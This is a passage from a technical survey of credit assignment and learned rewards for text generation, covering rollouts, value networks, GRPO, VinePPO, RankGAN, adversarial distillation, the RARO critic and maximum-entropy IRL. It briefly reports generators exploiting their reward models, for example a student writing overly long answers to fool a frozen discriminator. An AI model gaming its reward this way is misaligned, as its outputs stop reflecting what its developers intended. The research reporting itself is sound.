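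$$Q(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1};\,y_t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\bigl(Y^{(n)}\bigr) & t<T\\[2ex] D(y_1,\dots,y_T) & t=T\end{cases}$$

Here $Y^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th completion and $T$ is the length of the text. The last token needs no rollouts because the text is finished. Yu and colleagues sampled the completions from the generator, but noted that a simpler model could sample them faster.

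In the toy task, with the ideal discriminator and the untrained generator, the averages are as follows.

| Text so far | Possible completions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | all four texts | 0.38 |
| a | ab (0.71), aa (0.29) | 0.50 |
| b | ba (0.55), bb (0) | 0.27 |

When the generator writes "ba", the first letter lowers the expected score by 0.11 and the second raises it by 0.27. The two changes add up to 0.16, the amount REINFORCE would have given to each letter.

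These averages are exact only with unlimited rollouts. With one rollout each, "a" may turn into "aa" and "b" into "ba", which makes "b" look like the better start. This happens a quarter of the time. With four rollouts each, the order is wrong 12% of the time, and with sixteen, 0.4%.

The values also depend on the generator that completes the texts. If it learned to write "a" after every "b" while the discriminator stayed the same, a first "b" would be worth 0.55, more than a first "a". Rollouts therefore have to be repeated as training goes on.

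### The cost of a rollout at every token

Completing a text that stops after $t$ tokens takes $T-t$ new tokens. Doing this $N$ times at every position except the last takes

$$N\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(T-t)=\frac{N\,T(T-1)}{2}$$

extra tokens. With $N=16$, a 20-token sentence needs 3,040 extra tokens, and a 1,000-token text needs about 8 million. The discriminator also has to score every completion, which means 304 for the sentence and nearly 16,000 for the longer text.

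Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, found rollouts slow even for short replies. They trained a chatbot on film subtitles, using a discriminator that judged whether a person had written the reply, and sampled five rollouts per position. A batch of 128 examples took about a minute on one GPU, which was too slow for the amount of dialogue they had, so they spread the sampling over eight GPUs.

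It is hard to say how much the rollouts contributed to SeqGAN's results, because Yu and colleagues varied the length of likelihood training and the balance between generator and discriminator updates, but not the number of rollouts. Li and colleagues compared one reward per reply with a reward per token. They trained a separate evaluator to tell machine replies from human ones and measured its error rate, which is higher when the replies are more convincing. Token rewards raised the error rate, but by less than adversarial training itself did. The rate was 4.9% for a likelihood-trained chatbot that always picked the most likely word, 8.0% for adversarial training with one reward per reply, and 9.8% with token rewards.

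They also didn't make training stable. With the discriminator's reward alone, perplexity shot up after a few hours under both schemes. Li and colleagues explain that once the generator deteriorates, low rewards discourage its bad replies, but it almost never samples a good one to learn from. They fixed this by alternating adversarial updates with likelihood training on the human replies.

### Scoring unfinished texts

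Li and colleagues also tried training the discriminator on unfinished replies, so that it could score each position directly. Training on every beginning of every reply caused overfitting, because the first word of a 20-word reply appeared in 20 training examples. So they drew one beginning at random from each reply. This was much faster than rollouts, but the discriminator became less accurate, and they preferred rollouts when training time allowed.

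Direct scores also differ from rollout values in that they don't depend on what the generator writes next. In the toy task, an ideal discriminator for first letters would compare how often the experts and the generator start with each letter. It would give "a" a score of 0.7/1.2, or 0.58, and "b" 0.3/0.8, or 0.38, which is the same order as with rollouts. But if the generator learned to write "a" after every "b", the rollout value of "b" would rise to 0.55, while its direct score would stay at 0.38 because the generator would still start with "b" too often.

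That is still a sensible target for a generator meant to match the experts. ScratchGAN later used scores of this kind for every token without rollouts, although it needed hundreds of thousands of sentences.

### Features leaked from the discriminator

*Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017) introduced LeakGAN, which gives the generator some of the information the discriminator uses to compute its score. The discriminator turns a text into a long list of numbers, called features, and computes the score from a weighted sum of them. After every word, it passes the features of the text so far to a part of the generator called the manager. The manager outputs the direction in which the features should move next, and a second part, the worker, uses the latest directions to choose a word.

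The worker's reward is the similarity between the direction the manager set and the direction in which the features moved, so it can be computed at every word without completing the text. But the manager learns which directions lead to a high final score, and Guo and colleagues estimate that score by Monte Carlo search, so LeakGAN still needs rollouts. It also needs the discriminator's features to generate text, even after training.

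Guo and colleagues repeated SeqGAN's synthetic test and added sequences of 40 tokens.

| Oracle loss | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 9.04 | 10.41 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 | 10.31 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 | 7.19 |

SeqGAN's lead over likelihood training shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10 when the text length doubles, which fits the idea that a single final score is a poor training signal for long texts. LeakGAN's much larger lead is harder to interpret. Part of it comes from the generator's design, since LeakGAN was ahead before adversarial training began. Guo and colleagues also lowered the sampling temperature during generation, which by itself reduces the oracle loss.

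Their test with human readers used news sentences of at least 20 words, from systems trained on 200,000 sentences. Readers judged 55% of LeakGAN's sentences to be real, compared with 24% of SeqGAN's and 65% of the genuine ones. But Caccia and colleagues later matched or beat LeakGAN by adjusting the temperature of a generator trained by maximum likelihood.

### A language model as the discriminator

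A language model gives a probability to every token, so it can score each one directly. In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2018) used this to rewrite sentences in another style, such as turning negative reviews into positive ones, without paired examples. They trained a language model on sentences in the target style. If a rewritten sentence doesn't fit that style, the model gives it a low probability, and the probabilities of individual words show which ones don't fit.

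They also avoided REINFORCE, because updates based on a single sampled sentence were too noisy. Instead they used the Gumbel-softmax, which blends words so that the gradient can flow back from the language model. The method therefore needs no rollouts.

Yang, Hu and colleagues found that the language model usually did as well or better when they trained it only on real sentences and then froze it. When they also trained it to give generated sentences a low probability, as in a GAN, training became unstable and often diverged. One test was recovering sentences in which a cipher had replaced some or all of the words, using 200,000 plain and 200,000 enciphered sentences. With 60% of the vocabulary enciphered, the frozen model reached a BLEU score of 74.1, against 70.1 for an earlier system with convolutional discriminators. With the whole vocabulary enciphered, the earlier system was slightly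 better, at 50.8 against 49.3.

A frozen language model has the same weakness as the oracle loss, because it gives the highest reward to a generator that keeps repeating the most probable text. This is less of a problem in style transfer, where the generator also trains to reproduce its input sentences, which ties its output to their content. The language model still gave higher scores to short sentences, so Yang, Hu and colleagues divided the loss by the length and forced each output to be as long as its input. It also gave higher scores to common words, and the generator turned "my goodness it was so gross" into "my food it was so good".

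*Multi-Style Transfer with Discriminative Feedback on Disjoint Corpus* (2020) extended the method to several styles at once, with a separate language model for each. It notes that training a language model requires only text in the target style, whereas training a classifier also requires text in the other style.

### Learned value functions

Another way to avoid rollouts is to train a value network, a model that reads an unfinished text and predicts the average final reward that rollouts from it would get. A token's credit is then the change in this prediction when the generator adds the token. The value network learns from texts that the generator already writes for training, so it requires no extra sampling. PPO, the algorithm TextGAIL uses, normally includes a value network.

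The value network takes up memory because it is typically about as large as the generator (*DeepSeekMath*, 2024). *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the network's memory use at 112 GB for a generator with 7 billion parameters, including what the optimiser needs. *DeepSeekMath* also notes that the value network may be hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score.

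Kazemnejad and colleagues also measured how accurate a value network is. They trained a model with PPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and completed each partial solution 256 times to find its true chance of success. The value network's estimate was within 0.05 of that figure at most 65% of the time. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the network did about as well as chance for most of training.

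The usual diagnostic had not revealed the problem, because the network's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. A network could probably achieve that by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it couldn't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

Value networks remain in use. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains one for models that call external tools, but uses its estimates only at the boundaries between segments such as writing a query and extracting information from the result. A good query can therefore receive positive credit even if the model then misreads the result.

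### GRPO: the same score for every token

*DeepSeekMath* dropped the value network. In its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the generator writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt. In the basic version, each answer $i$ receives a single reward $r_i$, and every token in it gets the score

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

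Suppose a group in the toy task contains each of the four texts once, scored by the ideal discriminator. Then "ab" gets +1.20, "ba" +0.60, "aa" −0.37 and "bb" −1.43. Both letters of "ba" get +0.60, including the "b" that rollouts would have marked down. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that all tokens in a text get the same score whenever the only reward comes at the end. In that case, GRPO can identify the better answers in a group but not the tokens that made them better. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, so tokens in the same answer can get different scores.

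In return, GRPO needs far less generated text than rollouts do. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 64,000 tokens, and the generator trains on all of them. Rollouts for a single answer of that length take 8 million tokens. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Still, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an answer's score depends entirely on the others in its group.

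If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every score is zero and the generator learns nothing from them, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. With a verifier, this happens whenever the answers are all correct or all wrong. A discriminator's graded rewards would rarely be exactly equal. Dividing by the standard deviation would also magnify the tiny differences between an overly strong discriminator's rewards, but it would magnify any noise in them equally.

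The formula does not require a verifier, so a discriminator can supply the rewards without rollouts from unfinished texts. This weakens the part of the few-shot argument that relies on the computation that rollouts need.

### Rollouts return for reasoning

*InT* (2026) argues that in solutions with hundreds of steps, the noise from a single final score can overwhelm the learning signal. Researchers working on mathematical reasoning therefore returned to rollouts, but started them at the boundaries between steps. A 1,000-token answer with ten equal steps has nine such boundaries, and 16 rollouts from each take 72,000 tokens in total, less than 1% of the number needed to start at every token.

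In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used these rollouts to label training data. For about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, they had a language model complete the solution eight times from every step. They labeled a step good if at least one completion reached the right answer. They then trained a reward model on these labels, so reinforcement learning didn't need the rollouts.

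| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| PPO, reward for the whole solution | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO, reward for each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Wang and colleagues checked the labels by annotating 160 steps by hand. With four completions per step, 86% of the labels were right. More completions made the labels worse, because the model sometimes recovers from a bad step and reaches the right answer. Using the share of correct completions as the label avoids this problem, and these labels came closer to the human annotations as the number of completions grew. The labels were also much less accurate when the model making the completions had not seen the problems in training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation but consider it far cheaper than human annotation.

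VinePPO replaces PPO's value network with rollouts during training. Kazemnejad and colleagues ran nine rollouts from each step to estimate how the step changed the chance of success, and gave every token in the step that change. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. But the models matched PPO's best accuracy in so many fewer iterations that the total time fell by a factor of 1.5 for the larger model and 3 for the smaller. In tests on the smaller model with one, three and nine rollouts, more rollouts gave higher accuracy and shortened the total training time.

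Nine rollouts are enough even though their estimates can be noisy. If the chance of success is $p$, an estimate from $K$ rollouts has variance $p(1-p)/K$. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25, so with nine rollouts the standard error can reach 0.17. That is large when most steps barely change the chance of success, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found. But the error approaches 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, and many partial solutions almost always succeed or almost always fail. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, and were most accurate late in a solution, where the value network was least accurate.

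*ForkGRPO* (2026) measured how estimates improve with more rollouts for diffusion language models, which fill in a text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. It used 32 completions of each unfinished GSM8K solution to compute the reference values.

| Rollouts | Average error | Right about whether a segment helped or hurt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 84% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 92% |
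| 16 | 0.06 | 95% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the smaller sets do, because those sets are subsamples of the same 32 completions. They still suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first eight completions.

Other recent methods save tokens by using the answers themselves as rollouts. *TreeAdv* (2026) lets answers to the same prompt share a beginning and branch where the generator is uncertain. A token's credit is the average score of all the answers that contain it. Since the generator writes a shared beginning only once, this can use fewer tokens than GRPO. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), a model learning household tasks in a text-based simulation used 16% to 38% fewer tokens with trees than with separate GRPO attempts.

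*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge pick the segments that seem decisive and runs rollouts only there. *OPPO* (2026) gives the model the correct answer and computes how this changes the probability of each token the model wrote, which takes one extra pass through the text and no rollouts.

According to *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026), the instability that finer credit introduces may outweigh its benefits over long training runs. Yang, Jiang and colleagues report that most language model training still gives every token in an answer the same signal, and they consider it an open question whether learned value estimates could do better.

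The success of *Math-Shepherd* and VinePPO also depended on correct answers to check completions against. With a discriminator as the reward, extra rollouts would reduce sampling noise but not the discriminator's errors. If the discriminator scores a certain kind of ending too highly, every token that tends to lead there gets too much credit, no matter how many completions are averaged.

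## Ranking generated text against expert text

Extra rollouts don't help when a strong discriminator scores every generated text close to zero, because the averages are close to zero too. *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with RankGAN, which replaces the discriminator with a ranker, a model trained to place human texts above generated ones. Unlike a discriminator's score, the ranker's score for a text depends on the texts it is compared with. The generator gets a high reward when its text ranks above human ones.

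### How RankGAN scores a text

To score a text, the ranker needs two sets of other texts. The reference set $U$ contains human texts drawn at random from the training data. The comparison set $C$ contains the scored text's competitors, which are human texts if the scored text is generated and generated texts if it is human.

A convolutional network turns each text into a list of numbers, its features $f$. The ranker then computes the cosine similarity between the features of the text $y$ and those of a reference $u$:

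$$\alpha(y\mid u)=\frac{f(y)\cdot f(u)}{\lVert f(y)\rVert\,\lVert f(u)\rVert}$$

This is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The ranker does the same for every competitor and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(y\mid u,C)=\frac{\exp\bigl(\gamma\,\alpha(y\mid u)\bigr)}{\sum_{y'\in C\cup\{y\}}\exp\bigl(\gamma\,\alpha(y'\mid u)\bigr)}$$

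The final score, $R(y\mid U,C)$, is the average of these shares over the references. Because the references are random, a caption about a kitchen may be scored against a reference about a train. The ranker therefore has to find features that human captions share whatever their subject.

The parameter γ sets how sharply the score responds to differences in similarity. Suppose a human text has a similarity of 0.9 to the reference, and we rank two generated texts, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, against it separately.

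| γ | Score of the generated text at 0.8 | Score of the generated text at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |

At γ = 1, the better text scores only slightly higher than the worse one. At γ = 10 the difference is large, and at γ = 100 both texts score so low that the difference almost disappears. Lin and colleagues chose γ by experiment.

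The generator trains to maximise the average of $R(y\mid U,C^+)$ over its own texts, where $C^+$ contains human texts. It learns by policy gradient, with Monte Carlo rollouts to value unfinished texts. The ranker trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{human}}\bigl[\log R(y\mid U,C^-)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{generator}}\bigl[\log R(y\mid U,C^+)\bigr]$$

where $C^-$ contains generated texts. Lin and colleagues first wrote the second term as $+\log(1-R)$, as in the original GAN, but found that the ranker learned better with $-\log R$.

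In their test on synthetic sequences, each comparison involved one human text $h$, one generated text $g$ and one reference. The ranker's objective then simplifies, because the two shares have the same denominator, which cancels:

$$\log P(h)-\log P(g)=\gamma\,\bigl[\alpha(h\mid u)-\alpha(g\mid u)\bigr]$$

So the ranker just learns features that widen the gap in similarity. In the example with 0.9 and 0.8, the gap is 0.1.

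### Why relative scores might prevent saturation

A binary discriminator converts an unbounded raw score into a probability, so it can assign a generated text a one-in-ten-billion probability of being real. The ranker's cosine similarity is always between −1 and 1, so in a comparison between two texts, the loser's score is at least $1/(1+e^{2\gamma})$. This minimum is 0.12 at γ = 1 but only about two billionths at γ = 10.

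The method works only as long as the ranker's features separate better generated texts from worse ones. If the ranker gave every generated text the same low similarity, all of them would score 0.12 and the generator would learn nothing, even with a floor.

Guo and colleagues used a simpler idea from RankGAN in LeakGAN. They kept an ordinary discriminator but replaced its scores with values that depend only on each text's rank within the batch. The best text gets a reward near 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst nearly 0. These rewards stay the same however close the original scores were, so the method also magnifies differences that are only noise.

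RankGAN is in equilibrium when the generator's output exactly matches human writing and the ranker can no longer determine which text should rank higher. Lin and colleagues observed that training converged on four datasets. They did not prove that it always converges, and described how such a system reaches equilibrium as an open problem.

### RankGAN's results and later attempts to repeat them

On SeqGAN's synthetic test, RankGAN reached an oracle loss of 8.247, against 8.736 for SeqGAN. Lin and colleagues also trained RankGAN on 13,123 Chinese quatrains and asked 57 native speakers to rate poems from 1 to 10. RankGAN's poems averaged 4.52, SeqGAN's 3.58 and human poems 6.69. For image captions, with 80,000 training examples and 28 raters, RankGAN scored 4.61, SeqGAN 3.44 and human writers 6.42.

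The smallest dataset used to test RankGAN was *Romeo and Juliet*, with 2,500 training sentences. RankGAN's BLEU-4 score on it was 0.856, compared with 0.815 for SeqGAN and 0.635 for likelihood training. BLEU can't show whether a generator has learned to write like Shakespeare or has memorised phrases. None of these tests measured how varied the generated text was.

Other groups had trouble checking RankGAN's results because its code was not public. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, could not plot its learning curve alongside those of other models. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, wrote their own version of RankGAN and trained it on 10,000 image captions.

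| BLEU-4 measure | Likelihood training | SeqGAN | RankGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with training captions | 0.570 | 0.530 | 0.601 |
| Overlap with held-out captions | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.264 |
| Overlap among the generator's own captions (lower is more varied) | 0.583 | 0.670 | 0.762 |

RankGAN's output resembled the training captions most and the held-out captions least, which suggests memorisation. It was also the most repetitive. The team that ran the comparison included three of SeqGAN's authors and may have known SeqGAN better than RankGAN, but likelihood training also beat RankGAN on resemblance to held-out captions and on repetition.

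Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, ran each method five times on Zhu and colleagues' platform. On synthetic sequences, RankGAN still had a slightly lower oracle loss than SeqGAN, 8.42 against 8.63, but the standard deviations were 0.31 and 0.19. Its generator also had a higher loss on the oracle's sequences, meaning it assigned them lower probability, a sign of lost variety. When they added the two losses, the best totals were 15.01 for RankGAN, 15.00 for SeqGAN and 15.02 for likelihood training. By this measure, RankGAN gained quality by losing variety, without improving the balance between them.

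Twenty graduate students rated sentences from 1 to 5. RankGAN scored 2.91 on captions and 2.05 on news, while likelihood training scored 2.96 and 2.35, so RankGAN's original advantage is doubtful. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that RankGAN also needs more computation than other text GANs because it has to draw extra samples from the training data. Lin and colleagues found that larger reference and comparison sets made little difference to the results, so small sets can limit this extra computation.

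### An order that nobody judged

In adversarial ranking, the source of each text is known, so the training program ranks the expert's text first without anyone comparing the texts to see which is better. Training on human preferences requires that comparison.

These comparisons need no human judges, and the program can produce new ones whenever the generator changes. But the order depends only on who wrote each text, so if the generator writes a better text than the expert's, the ranker still has to learn to put the expert's first. This could happen, since human raters found ColdGAN's questions more fluent than the ones people had written. In that case, the reward pushes the generator back towards the expert's habits, which is right if the aim is to match the experts but not if it is to write as well as possible.

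### GAD: a preference model without preferences

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used an assumed order of this kind for distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher. Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which returns only text and not the probabilities behind it. In their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the student is the generator, and a discriminator of the same size gives each answer a single number, $D$. The discriminator trains to minimise

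$$-\log\sigma\bigl(D(x,y_{\text{teacher}})-D(x,y_{\text{student}})\bigr)$$

This is the usual loss for human preferences, known as the Bradley–Terry loss, with the teacher's answer always in the preferred position.

The student's reward is $D(x,y_{\text{student}})$, so only the discriminator's training compares the student's answer with the teacher's. Subtracting the teacher's score from the reward would not change the student's updates, because the student is trained with GRPO on eight answers to each prompt, all paired with the same teacher answer, and GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward.

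In theory, training the discriminator on pairs should make no difference either. Let $p$ be the teacher's probability of writing an answer and $q$ the student's. An ideal discriminator trained on real-or-fake labels has a raw score of $\log(p/q)$. One trained on pairs has the same score plus a constant that can differ between prompts, which GRPO removes. The constant arises because the pairwise loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

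Real discriminators are not ideal, and Chi and colleagues found that the choice mattered. They used GPT-4o to score a 3-billion-parameter student's answers to held-out chat prompts and three other sets of instructions.

| Training method | Chat prompts | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| GAD, real-or-fake labels | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| GAD, pairs | 48.9 | 47.9 |

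Most of the gain over fine-tuning disappears when the discriminator is trained on real-or-fake labels instead of rankings, possibly because comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels out whatever the prompt contributes to both scores, so the discriminator has less to learn.

The training set had 200,000 prompts, each with an answer from the teacher. GAD beat fine-tuning for all five students, which came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1 on chat prompts with GAD and 50.6 with fine-tuning, while the teacher scored 51.7. A perfect imitator would only match its teacher, so the GAD score must reflect something besides imitation. Part of the explanation may be length, since the student's answers averaged 439 tokens and the teacher's 329, a difference that a good discriminator should have learned to penalise. But human annotators also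 chose GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison.

GAD still has the weaknesses of earlier adversarial methods. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they skipped the discriminator's warm-up training, a 7-billion-parameter student did slightly worse than with fine-tuning alone. Making the discriminator larger than the student did not help.

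GAD can also reduce the variety of the student's answers. With an ideal discriminator, the student's updates would reduce $\mathrm{KL}[Q\,\|\,P]$, the divergence whose first term is the oracle loss. This divergence penalises the student much more for writing answers the teacher would not write than for leaving out answers the teacher would write. In a small simulation, Chi and colleagues trained a student too simple to match its teacher fully. Likelihood training spread the student's probability over everything the teacher produced, while GAD concentrated it on the part the student could imitate well. They regard this concentration as an advantage for a small model.

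### Allowing a tie

A ranker that must always pick a winner chooses arbitrarily when two texts are equally convincing. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues added a third option, "indistinguishable". They train a discriminator to compare two texts at a time. In pairs of one human and one generated text, the human text counts as better, while two texts from the same source count as indistinguishable. Ten human and ten generated texts therefore give 190 training pairs, but still only ten examples of expert writing.

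They also rewarded the generator for beating its own earlier sentences instead of human ones, because early in training a generated sentence nearly always loses to a human one. To teach the discriminator to compare two generated sentences, they showed it pairs in which the sentence from late in likelihood training was labelled better than the one from early on.

They tested these choices on image captions, measuring quality by a separate language model's perplexity (lower is better). Likelihood training scored 338 and a version with absolute scores 342. Comparing generated captions with human ones gave 277, and comparing them with the generator's earlier captions gave 231. Removing the tie option raised the last figure to 292. Human raters also preferred the full system to likelihood training, by 3.84 to 2.96 on captions and 2.65 to 2.35 on news. However, the full system's sentences were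 slightly less varied, and likelihood training came closer to real text on a Fréchet distance between sentence embeddings.

### RARO: a critic that reasons

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies comparison with ties to models that reason before answering. In its method, RARO, a critic receives a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the generator. The critic reasons in writing, then labels one answer as the expert's or declares a tie. No program checks the answers during training, so Damani and colleagues group RARO with methods that replace the verifier entirely with a discriminator.

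| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the generator's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

For mathematics, the critic receives a reward of 0.55 for declaring a tie, and the generator receives 0.6. If the critic's best guess is right with probability $c$, guessing gives it an average reward of $c$, so declaring a tie is better whenever $c$ is below 0.55. When the generator matches the experts exactly, $c$ is 0.5, so the critic should always declare a tie, and the generator always receives 0.6. Without the tie option, equally good answers would receive 1 or 0 at random. In one of Cai and colleagues' runs, the critic settled at declaring ties about 70% of the time.

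One language model acts as both critic and generator, with a different prompt for each role, and GRPO trains it in both. Half of the critic's training pairs contain older answers from the generator. Without them, the generator cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, until the critic rated every pair a tie and learning stopped.

Cai and colleagues used three datasets. Countdown has 131,000 puzzles, each solved by writing an expression that combines four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the expert answers. DeepMath has about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The third dataset has about 40,000 published poems, for which GPT-5 wrote matching prompts. The table shows accuracy on the first two datasets and, for the third, how often GPT-5 preferred the generated poem to the expert's.

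| Method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the generator's own probabilities | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Training with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

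Iterative DPO is the most informative baseline because it shares RARO's assumption that the expert's answer is better than the generated one, but trains the generator directly on pairs of these answers, without a critic. On DeepMath, this made the model worse than before training, so the assumption does not explain RARO's gains by itself. The reward computed from the generator's own probabilities is higher when the generator's reasoning makes the expert's answer more probable.

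RARO performs worse than training with a verifier on both tasks that have a verifier. The gap is 3.3 points on Countdown and 8.7 on DeepMath. On DeepMath, it is 9.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6.7 for a 3-billion-parameter model. RARO also needs more training steps to reach a given accuracy on Countdown, because the critic's judgments are not useful until it has had some training, and each step takes 15% to 32% longer. On poems, where the method is most needed, the rewards oscillated during training. The win rate of 25%, as judged by GPT-5, is also well below the 50% that would indicate no preference.

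The critic remains useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to pick one through a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

They also tested the smallest model on DeepMath with parts of the system removed one at a time. The full method reached 41.3%, a version without ties reached 38.6%, and a version whose critic saw one answer at a time reached 36.9%, barely above the 35.7% from supervised fine-tuning. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the evidence that allowing ties helps is weak, and the evidence that comparing answers helps is only somewhat stronger. Together with the results for GAD and for Zhou and colleagues' system, these results suggest that relative scoring usually helps. It isn't always necessary, since Bou and colleagues later used a judge that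 scores one answer at a time and matched the results of training with a verifier.

Comparison has an advantage in mathematics that may not carry over to other writing. DeepMath's expert answers are short and correct, so even without knowing which answer is the expert's, the critic can check whether the two agree. If they do, a tie is the obvious verdict. Agreement may be less useful for judging poems, since two good poems on the same theme can have no lines in common.

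RARO also needs an expert answer to every question it trains on, because its critic compares the generated answer with the expert one. With 16 expert answers, RARO could train on only 16 questions. A discriminator that scores each answer on its own can, once trained, also score answers to new prompts that have no expert answer.

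## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

A discriminator's scores suit only the generator it was trained against, so they have to change as the generator does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is used to learn a reward that depends only on the experts and gives their texts close to the highest possible score. Developers could then keep that reward after training and use it on other generators or to choose between finished texts.

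### Many rewards fit the same texts

Inferring a reward from expert texts is difficult because too many rewards make those texts optimal. Even a reward of zero for every text does so, since it makes all texts equally good. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) distinguish two ambiguities: many optimal policies can explain one set of demonstrations, and many rewards can explain one optimal policy.

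The second ambiguity remains even when we know exactly how often the experts write each text. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that a change called potential-based shaping never alters which behaviour is optimal. It replaces the reward $r$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which we can set to 1 for text. When we add up the rewards over a whole text, each $\Phi$ in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the values for the finished text and the prompt remain. If $\Phi$ is zero for all finished texts, every answer to a prompt gains or loses the same amount.

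The toy task shows what this means for token-level rewards. Both of the following rewards give each text the same total, apart from rounding.

| Text | Reward only at the end (1st letter, 2nd letter) | Reward spread out (1st letter, 2nd letter) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0, −0.51 | −0.36, −0.15 | −0.51 |
| ba | 0, −1.20 | −1.20, 0 | −1.20 |
| aa | 0, −2.30 | −0.36, −1.95 | −2.30 |

Shaping turns the first reward into the second, with $\Phi$ equal to −0.36 after "a" and −1.20 after "b". The second reward penalizes an opening "b" immediately, while the first gives no information until the text is finished, but no number of expert texts could show which reward is right. When an IRL method learns a reward for each token, the expert texts therefore constrain only the totals. How the total is divided among the tokens depends on the design of the reward model and the course of its training.

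### The maximum-entropy model

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, deals with the first ambiguity. It assumes that the experts choose their texts at random, but favour texts with a higher reward:

$$p_\phi(y)=\frac{\exp\bigl(R_\phi(y)\bigr)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\exp\bigl(R_\phi(y')\bigr)$$

Here $R_\phi(y)$ is the total reward of the text $y$, $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A text whose reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The method gets its name because this distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions over texts with the same average reward.

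A reward of zero for every text no longer fits, because it implies that the experts write all four texts equally often. The best fit is the logarithm of the experts' probabilities plus any constant, which gives the totals in the table above. None of the ten expert texts is "bb", so its best reward is minus infinity. Ten texts are too few to justify ruling it out completely, so practical methods have to limit how closely the reward model fits them.

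Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the $N$ expert texts $y_1,\dots,y_N$ as probable as possible, so it maximises

$$J(\phi)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}R_\phi(y_n)-\log Z$$

The derivative of the second term is an average over the model's own texts:

$$\nabla_\phi\log Z=\frac1Z\sum_y \exp\bigl(R_\phi(y)\bigr)\nabla_\phi R_\phi(y)=\sum_y p_\phi(y)\,\nabla_\phi R_\phi(y)$$

The full gradient is therefore

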